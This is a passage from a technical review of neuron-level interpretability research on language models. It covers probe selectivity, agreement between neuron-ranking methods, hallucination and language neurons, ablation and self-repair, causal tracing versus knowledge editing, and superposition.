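To measure how well a probe can memorise words and their labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Paris" might always be a verb, for example. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can only learn them word by word. They define the selectivity of a probe as

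probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, and is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was far better at memorising the random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

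Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

That explanation also points to a problem with the method, because random labels depend on the identity of the word, which activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Its own probe got 74.5% on random parts of speech, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises easily or that the activations make words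 easy to identify.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early steps, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they did not rely only on position.

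In the comparison of rankings, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe with every ranking above a certain number of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that part of the Gaussian probe's accuracy comes from memorisation rather than from the ranking. The Gaussian probe did well even with bad rankings on most of the part-of-speech combinations. Pronouns, articles and other function words are few and frequent, so memorising them raises accuracy.

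### Judging a method by its agreement with others

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* shows that probe accuracy is a weak measure of how well a method selects neurons. A probe on 100 random dimensions of a BERT layer recognised parts of speech with 92% accuracy on average, compared with 95% to 98% for dimensions selected by four methods. The paper instead proposes a voting approach that scores each method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the others, on the assumption that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative.

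The measure of overlap is the intersection over union of two lists, also called the Jaccard index. For parts of speech in BERT, the averages were:

| Method | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.27 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, absolute (L1) penalty | 0.24 |
| Linear probe, squared (L2) penalty | 0.18 |
| Intersection over union | 0.16 |
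| Gaussian probe | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 0.02 |

Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, the figure given in the paper's summary. The difference of means shared up to 66% of its neurons with the probe that uses both penalties. For two lists of 50, that means 33 shared neurons out of 67 different ones, a Jaccard index of 0.49. The L2 probe shared at most 29% of its neurons with any other method, although its neurons gave the highest accuracy in the probe test.

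The result of a vote also depends on which methods are included. Three of the six are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. The paper acknowledges that similar methods could form a "lobby", and that a method could get a low score for finding a different but equally good set of neurons. Even methods that work differently may share a bias. For example, differences of means and penalised probes both favour neurons with large activations, so some of their agreement could come from the scale of the activations. Repeating the vote with z-scored activations would test this.

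Related methods also agree in newer models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared methods that each selected 30% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The methods that trace the output back to individual units had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 to 0.68, against 0.18 for random sets of the same size. Methods based on the size of weights or activations reached only 0.44 and 0.37 in the MLP blocks of the two models, respectively. One tracing method, "Consensus-2", presumably combines the others, which would raise their agreement.

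An alternative to a vote is to put all the methods through the same causal test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for eight scoring methods and a shuffled baseline.

### Hallucination neurons re-examined

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' search for H-Neurons, the MLP neurons that predict false answers, and then tested whether the selected neurons were special. They used Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with three sets of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches).

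The models answered every question ten times. Cavus and colleagues labelled a question faithful if all ten answers were correct and hallucinated if none were, and discarded the rest. Refusals counted as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would also be labelled hallucinated. The team then computed the CETT score, a neuron's share of its layer's MLP output, for all 348,160 MLP neurons and trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to predict the label from these scores. Neurons with a non-zero weight counted as H-Neurons.

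Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. Their probes used two to nine neurons and reached AUCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open in Gemma, and 0.74, 0.96 and 0.61 in MedGemma. They say that their margins over chance on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed those of the original study, but they compare AUC margins with accuracy margins, which are on different scales. Discarding the mixed cases also probably made their task easier.

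They then ran five diagnostics:

1. **Correlation.** Does each selected neuron have a close correlate (above 0.7 or below −0.7) among the neurons that the probe did not select?
2. **Bootstrap stability.** Does the probe select the same neurons when trained on random resamples of the data?
3. **Sparse against dense.** Does a probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over many neurons, rank the same neurons highest?
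4. **Intervention.** Does suppressing the selected neurons have more effect than suppressing random neurons in the same layers?
5. **Overlap.** Do other datasets and models lead to the same neurons?

They ran the first three only on Gemma, where the probes selected 22 neurons in total (for TriviaQA, they used a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine):

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
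|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons with a close correlate | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that the L2 probe also ranks highest | 10% | 25% | 0% |

19 of the 22 neurons had a close correlate that the probe had not selected. A useful comparison would be how many randomly chosen neurons have one. If most do, the result reflects how redundant MLP neurons are in general, although the selected neurons would still be just as replaceable.

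The bootstrap results are below the minimum of 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest, but far above chance. For lists of ten, a Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two resamples had about six neurons in common, while random lists from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. Agreement would probably be lower with fresh data, since any two resamples share many questions.

### Why an L1 penalty picks one neuron and drops its neighbour

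An L1 penalty is the same however a probe divides a given weight between two copies of a neuron. If neurons X and Y are near-copies, tiny differences in how well they fit the training data therefore decide which one gets the weight. If X fits slightly better and gets it, Y gets a non-zero weight only if using it would reduce the remaining error by more than the added penalty. Y contains almost nothing that X lacks, so its weight stays at exactly zero. In another sample of the same data, Y may fit slightly better, and then X gets zero.

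With L2 regularization, 50 nearly identical neurons would each receive about a fiftieth of the weight, so it's possible that none would reach the top ten. This can explain why the L1 and L2 probes shared so few top neurons even though both predicted the same labels.

The number of neurons an L1 probe keeps depends on the strength of the penalty and on the data, so it is not a property of the model. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, L1 probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons.

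### What suppression and other datasets showed

For the intervention, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by zero and asked 500 new questions. They did this for one dataset per model:

| Share of correct answers | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
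| Random neurons suppressed | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The table supports this only weakly. Their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with the suppression of random neurons. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma.

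If these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should make answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, as we would expect if any disturbance does slight damage.

In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists had four neurons in common, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists had one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists had none. Three neurons from Gemma's TriviaQA list were also on MedGemma's BioASQ list. All the non-zero overlaps are far above chance. MedGemma is a further-trained version of Gemma and may have kept many of its neurons' functions, which could explain the overlap between the models. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, recurred in both a different dataset and a different model, which makes it a good candidate for a separate test.

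### Chinese and English neurons

The probes for hallucination neurons differed only in their penalty or their data. Wu and colleagues instead changed the score used to rank neurons when they looked for language neurons in the 17 models they audited. They used 44 matched Chinese and English sentences, 32 to select MLP neurons and 12 for testing. They switched off the top neurons for one language and checked whether the loss rose more on that language than on the other.

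With gradient times activation as the score, this worked for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the average loss per token by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. An increase of 10.7 makes the correct tokens about 44,000 times less likely.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in nine models, ranking neurons by how much their activations differed between the languages. Chinese and English neurons each passed the test in seven models this time. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, although Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed.

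One possible explanation is that most of these models are worse at Chinese, so removing neurons damages their Chinese more easily. Neurons with a high gradient score for English may include many that matter for all text. Removing those would hurt Chinese more than English, so they would not count as English neurons. Ranking by the difference in activation would exclude most of them. The effect sizes fit this explanation. The excess damage to Chinese was between 1.0 and 3.3 in the seven Qwen models, whose Chinese developer presumably trained them on much more Chinese text, and between 4.6 and 9.8 in the other ten. Three of the five models with significant English neurons were Qwen models.

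Adding the excess damage for the two languages cancels out a general weakness in Chinese, because that weakness raises one number and lowers the other. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the models have neurons that matter more for one language than for the other, but the experiment does not establish that Chinese has more of them.

### LAPE against the overlap of distributions

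*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares LAPE, which counts how often a neuron is active, with its own newer method, which uses full activation distributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE picked 4,587 MLP neurons and the newer method picked 2,972 for single languages. They shared 989, compared with about 30 expected by chance, but the Jaccard index was only 0.15. It was 0.14 in the smaller SmolLM3-3B.

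To compare the groups, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the increase in loss on Wikipedia text:

| Model and group | Neurons | Increase in the target language | Increase in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Llama, both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Llama, newer method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
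| SmolLM3, LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 |
| SmolLM3, both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 |
| SmolLM3, newer method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 |

The neurons that both methods selected were the most specific to their language, which gives some support to selecting neurons by a vote among methods. But keeping only these neurons would have discarded most of those with a strong effect. In SmolLM3, the neurons that only the newer method found did about as much damage per neuron as the shared ones, and there were twice as many of them.

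This intervention favours the newer method, which selects neurons because their activations differ between languages. As a control, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by equally many standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift does not explain the damage. The damage does depend on the replacement value. Setting the newer method's 188 English neurons in Llama to zero raised the loss on English by 0.011, compared with 1.466 when they were set to their average from other languages. Many of these neurons are already close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little. When neurons were set to zero, LAPE's did more damage than the newer method's for Chinese and Japanese.

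The number of neurons classed as Chinese depends heavily on which languages are compared. LAPE found 715 in Llama, while the newer method found 27 for Chinese alone and 232 shared by Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of those 232 raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Wu and colleagues compared Chinese only with English, so they would have counted such shared neurons as Chinese.

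### Are the different sets copies of one signal?

If 50 neurons carry the same signal, two methods can each pick five of them, share none, and both be right. Cavus and colleagues favour this reading and describe the H-Neurons as a sparse sample from a larger group of correlated neurons. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although a new search on BioASQ selected none of the same neurons, so both sets of neurons evidently carried the signal. But the transfer was incomplete. With its original cutoff, the probe classified only 54% of the BioASQ cases correctly, averaged over the two classes, where guessing gives 50%.

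Redundancy does not explain every disagreement between methods. In the language experiment, damage per neuron was roughly five to ten times smaller for the neurons found only by LAPE than for those found only by the newer method, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

Correlated neurons may also do different things. CETT measures the length of the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream but not its direction, so two neurons could have perfectly correlated CETT scores and push the model's output in opposite directions. Neurons whose scores are correlated on trivia questions may not be correlated on other text.

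Several experiments could test for redundancy. The conditional probing described earlier would show whether one set of neurons adds information to a probe that already has the other. If the sets are copies, it would add almost nothing. Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on neurons that correlate closely with the selected ones. If these neurons are copies, the effect should be the same as intervening on the selected ones. Researchers could also suppress both sets at once. If each set can replace the other, suppressing either alone should have little effect, and suppressing both should have a much larger effect than the sum of the two.

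Finally, one could group correlated neurons into clusters and check whether two methods choose neurons from the same clusters. Large clusters make agreement by chance more likely, so this comparison would need a baseline of random neuron lists grouped in the same way.

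## Do the highest-scoring neurons drive what the model does?

A high concept score shows that a neuron's activity correlates with a concept. To test whether the model relies on that activity, researchers change it while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Damaging almost any part of a network hurts performance somewhat, so the design of the test matters as much as the size of the drop.

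### Five ways to change an activation

Neuron B2 in the six-neuron example has a mean activation of 6 on place names and 4 on other tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. If 5% of tokens are place names, its overall mean is 4.1. The common interventions change its activation on a typical place name as follows:

| Intervention | New activation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero means "no information" |
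| Mean ablation | 4.1 | The average is neutral |
| Resample ablation | Its value in a random other text, usually near 4 | Unrelated text is a fair replacement |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value in a matched prompt without the concept, about 4 | The two prompts differ only in the concept |
| Amplification, here doubling | 12 | The model treats unusually large values like normal ones |

Zero ablation puts B2 four standard deviations below its usual value on ordinary tokens. Later layers then receive an input that rarely occurred in training, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Zeroing can also change too little, as it did for the English neurons in Llama that were already close to zero on English text.

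Mean ablation avoids most extreme values, but it can set a neuron to a value it never takes, such as the average for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Resampling gives realistic values, but they bring in information from the other text, so researchers have to average over many draws. Counterfactual ablation is the most targeted. Replacing B2's activation in "She missed Paris" with its activation in "She missed Peter" removes only what distinguishes the two sentences. The result applies to the contrast between places and persons, and another matched prompt could give a different result.

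Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. If a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, m the midpoint between a and its activation on the matched prompt, and v the new value, then

dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

The dose is +1 if nothing changes and −1 for a full counterfactual swap. For B2, mean ablation has a dose of −0.9 and zero ablation a dose of −5, so zeroing moves the neuron three times as far as the swap. If its activations on the two prompts were 6 and 5.8, zeroing would have a dose of −59. Researchers who zero a neuron on many prompts therefore apply a different dose to each prompt, without choosing the doses.

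### Random neurons and other concepts

The usual control is to ablate an equal number of random neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also match the type of component, comparing MLP blocks with MLP blocks. But a random neuron may be nearly inactive, and ablating it then disturbs the model much less than ablating a strongly active concept neuron. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this problem for whole blocks of an image model, using control disturbances that match the real ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. One version keeps the size of every channel's change and flips only signs.

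A further control checks whether the neurons matter for this concept in particular. Li and Subramani compute a specificity gap for each task:

gap = accuracy lost on the task when ablating its own neurons − average accuracy lost on it when ablating other tasks' neurons.

If ablating the place-name neurons lowers the score on a place-name test by 30 points, but ablating the neurons for verbs or colours lowers it by 28, the test is probably just easy to disrupt. Researchers would miss this if they checked only whether ablating the place-name neurons lowers place-name scores more than verb scores. Wu and colleagues' search for Chinese neurons may have had that problem.

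### When the rest of the network makes up for the loss

A neuron can matter even if ablating it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single forward pass, without the retraining that let Lo and colleagues' models regain a concept.

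Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3. On a million tokens of ordinary text, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

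Some of the repair happens without any other component reacting. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the rescaling factor by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Much of the rest comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when that output is removed. The neurons that do this vary from prompt to prompt.

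Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons do not switch on in response to damage. They studied true/false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and varied the dose applied to one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution of a typical later component changed along a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose.

The researchers picked 81 later components because they write words related to truth or falsity, and fitted a line to three doses for each. The lines predicted two further doses reasonably well, whereas a backup that stays idle until the main neuron fails would produce a bend. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and for 52 of these it was negative, meaning that they work against the main neurons' signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked,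 much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because swapping an activation for its counterfactual does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

These two accounts lead to different readings of a weak ablation effect. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 1. If a counterweight was subtracting 2 all along, the neuron's net contribution in the intact model is 1. If an idle backup became active after the ablation and added 2, the net contribution was 3, and the ablation hides most of it. The small drop does not show that the neuron does nothing in either case.

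### The ranking that served probes worst

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether a model uses the same neurons that work best for a probe. They compared the three neuron rankings from their probing experiments, where ranking by difference of means had usually done worst.

They first tried zero ablation in multilingual BERT. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's predictions. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", or punctuation. The three rankings hardly differed.

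They then pushed the top neurons towards another label. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, for example, they set

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for past − mean for present),

where α falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. An intervention counted as a success if the model predicted the same word with a different label, such as "made" for "makes". Changing "makes" to "prepared" did not count. With 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2, this succeeded for 37% of words, compared with 0% for zeroing the same neurons. The results at layer 12 were as follows, with the number of neurons at which the success rate levelled off in brackets:

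| | Difference of means | Linear probe | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 46% (30) | 51% (60) | 41% (120) |
| Spanish number | 40% (80) | 23% (150) | 16% (140) |
| Spanish gender | 35% (60) | 26% (130) | 16% (110) |

Difference of means did best in most of Antverg and Belinkov's tests and usually needed the fewest neurons. They conclude that it selects neurons that the model uses more. The method also caused more unrelated errors, so some of the neurons it selects serve other purposes.

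However, the intervention favours ranking neurons by their difference of means, because it moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The top-ranked neurons are therefore the ones it moves furthest. Moving every neuron by an equal share of the residual stream's length would be a fairer test. The comparison between the two probes is less open to this objection. The Gaussian probe was often the more accurate classifier, yet the neurons it selected mostly changed the output less than the linear probe's did.

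### Language, reasoning and truth

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They then ranked every unit, meaning each residual-stream dimension after each layer, by how much more active it was on the sentences, relative to how much its activity varied. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units.

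They ablated the top units in ten of the models. Removing the top 0.125% of units, about 160 in the Llama model, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With its top 1% of units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% were removed.

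This shows that the selected units matter, but it is weaker evidence that they are specific to language. They may include dimensions with massive activations, which a model needs for any kind of text and which random sampling will rarely pick. A comparison with random units of similar typical activation size would help rule this out. The researchers also looked for reasoning units and social-inference units in the same way. Ablating the reasoning units had a significant effect in only three of the ten models, and ablating the social-inference units had one in only four.

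Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a clearer division. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each MLP neuron by the difference between its two activations, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. This estimates what counterfactual ablation would do. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on the other tasks:

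| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, the drop averaged 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The cross-domain drop is a better control than ablating random neurons, because these neurons are all important for something. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Shared vocabulary could explain part of the pattern, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. But GPT-2, which represents such words and cannot solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else.

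Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues chose them by how selectively they respond. That may be one reason why only the later study found reasoning neurons consistently, although its models were also larger. Its results show that small sets of neurons can be specific to a kind of task, but not that ranking neurons by activation would find them. A layer profile would not have revealed these separate sets, because the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although the language neurons were also common in early ones.

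In one case, the neurons that stood out by their activations were also important to the model's verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their main neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing one MLP neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53%. In the other three models, replacing the activations of two neurons reduced it by 54% to 57%. The experiment covered only one-word verdicts on short statements that the model had judged correctly.

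### One neuron for Obama

Yona and colleagues picked the Obama neuron by a score that rewards strong and consistent responses:

score = (mean z-score)² / standard deviation of the z-scores.

They suppressed the top-ranked neuron for an entity, and also tested whether activating it is enough for the model to recall facts about that entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of many entities. Then they set the top-ranked neuron for Obama to the value it normally has when the question names him.

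They did this for 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly when it sees the name. The right answer's first token was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% both when they activated another entity's neuron and when they activated none. The top-ranked neuron was also the same for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and was similarly stable for acronyms such as FBI and for Paris in several languages, so it responds to more than one string of characters.

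The 63.3% is a favourable estimate because the researchers used only neurons that had passed the suppression test and picked the best activation strength for each entity. In the other six models, the top-ranked neurons were also mostly in early layers, but the interventions worked less well. There is therefore good evidence of single neurons for well-known entities in one model, but a similar-looking neuron in another model may not have the same function.

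### Facts and tasks without a fixed set of neurons

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for locating facts about an entity, rather than the entity itself, in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rephrase 1,000 facts and applied the methods to every version. If "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" draw on one stored fact, a method should locate it in the same place. The paper gives conflicting figures for the individual methods, but the overlap between phrasings never exceeded 37.3%.

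Changing random neurons, as a control, also had the expected effect surprisingly often. Doubling the activations of the neurons located for a fact raised the probability of the correct answer in 85.1% of cases, and doubling random ones raised it in 72.3%. Zeroing the located neurons lowered it in 72.4% of cases, and zeroing random ones lowered it in 82.6%. These counts treat a tiny shift in probability the same as the loss of the fact, but they do show that a change in the expected direction is hardly evidence that the method located the right neurons. Huang and colleagues had more success with neurons for whole abilities such as arithmetic, which fits the results of Han and colleagues.

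Li and Subramani found a similar tension for tasks. In five models and on six tasks, they selected the 10% of units that contributed most to each individual answer. For each task they then kept the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with MLP neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
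| Share of an example's units that recur across the task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same large components recur reliably for every task, so ablating another task's components does about as much harm as ablating the task's own. The recurring neurons are much more specific, but they are a small part of what the model uses on any one example. In models of this size, 3.9% is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. The other neurons the model uses vary from one addition problem to the next. A set of "addition neurons" can therefore pass a specificity test while leaving out most of the neurons that contribute to a particular sum.

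The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons are selected. A second method gave the same contrast between components and neurons, but the neurons it selected for a given task overlapped little with those selected by the first (average Jaccard index 0.16). In one of the six tasks, which involves identifying who receives an object from two possible people, ablating the recurring neurons didn't lower accuracy.

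### Personality traits in a probe and in the answer

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared how changing neuron activations affects a probe and the model's answer. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion. For each trait, they ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by average precision, the score Suau and colleagues used for expert units. Then they set the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to very high values and the top 30% for the statement's actual trait to very low ones.

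At layer 16, this made a probe predict the target trait in up to about 80% of cases. When asked to name the trait, the model switched to the target in at most about 50% of cases, even though the researchers intervened in all layers. It often named a third trait instead, usually extraversion. When the researchers changed only layer 16, the model's answer almost never switched to the target.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of what the model uses. The researchers chose the neurons because they separate the five labels on these 60 statements, and the probe learned the labels from the same statements at the same layer. Giving the neurons values typical of another label should therefore mislead the probe, whether or not later layers use them. The effect on the model's answer is the better test, but the researchers had to change a large share of the model's MLP neurons to produce it. The answer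 was also a single word from a list of five, so the experiment does not show that the model would write like an extravert.

### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

The best-known dispute about localization concerns ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for changing single facts in a language model. They chose which layer to edit with a procedure called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing finds the right layer.

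Causal tracing needs three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to, say, 0.4, restoring those layers has recovered 43% of the lost probability, and the researchers treat the fact as partly located there. ROME then changes the writing vectors of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer for the same subject.

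Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

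These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, which leaves tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the noised input that tracing uses.

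They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written to the residual stream. If so, causal tracing may correctly show which activations carry a fact without showing where an edit would change it. They studied only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later work mostly supports them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that reached the same conclusion with additional models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the prompt was phrased, which is too imprecise for a method that edits one layer.

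*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. The LLaDA result doesn't necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing effects and editing success can both be higher on average in, say, the early layers, even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help to choose which layer to edit for that fact.

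A successful edit at one site is also weak evidence that the concept is located there, unless equally optimised edits at other sites fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that researchers had selected because probes could read truthfulness from them. With optimised interventions, editing 16 randomly chosen heads worked as well as editing the selected ones. The paper then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each worked as well as the selected group, although probes could not read truthfulness well from any of the five.

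## Is the single neuron the right unit?

Nearly all the rankings so far treat neurons as the natural units and score each one by how well it matches a concept. But a network can also store a concept as a pattern over many neurons. Every neuron may then get a mediocre score, even if the layer as a whole identifies the concept perfectly.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts. Each concept applies to 10% of tokens, and no two apply to the same token.

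| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Months | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Colours | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of neuron 1 with the labels is 0.56 for place names, 0.56 for months and −0.68 for colours. For neuron 2 it is 0.68, −0.56 and −0.56. Both neurons seem moderately related to everything. Yet the sum is positive only for place names, the difference only for months, and the negative of the sum only for colours. Each concept has a direction, a fixed weighted combination of the neurons, that identifies it without error. (A negative value in neuron 1 still singles out colours, but a fourth concept stored as −3 and 3 would remove that clue and have an exact direction of its own.)

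This way of storing more concepts than there are neurons is called superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), networks do it by using almost orthogonal directions, which causes some interference. In the example, "Orange" as the name of a town would be both a place name and a colour, and the two patterns would cancel to zero. This does little harm if such tokens are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models contain information about people who are not very prominent, presumably more people than the models have neurons.

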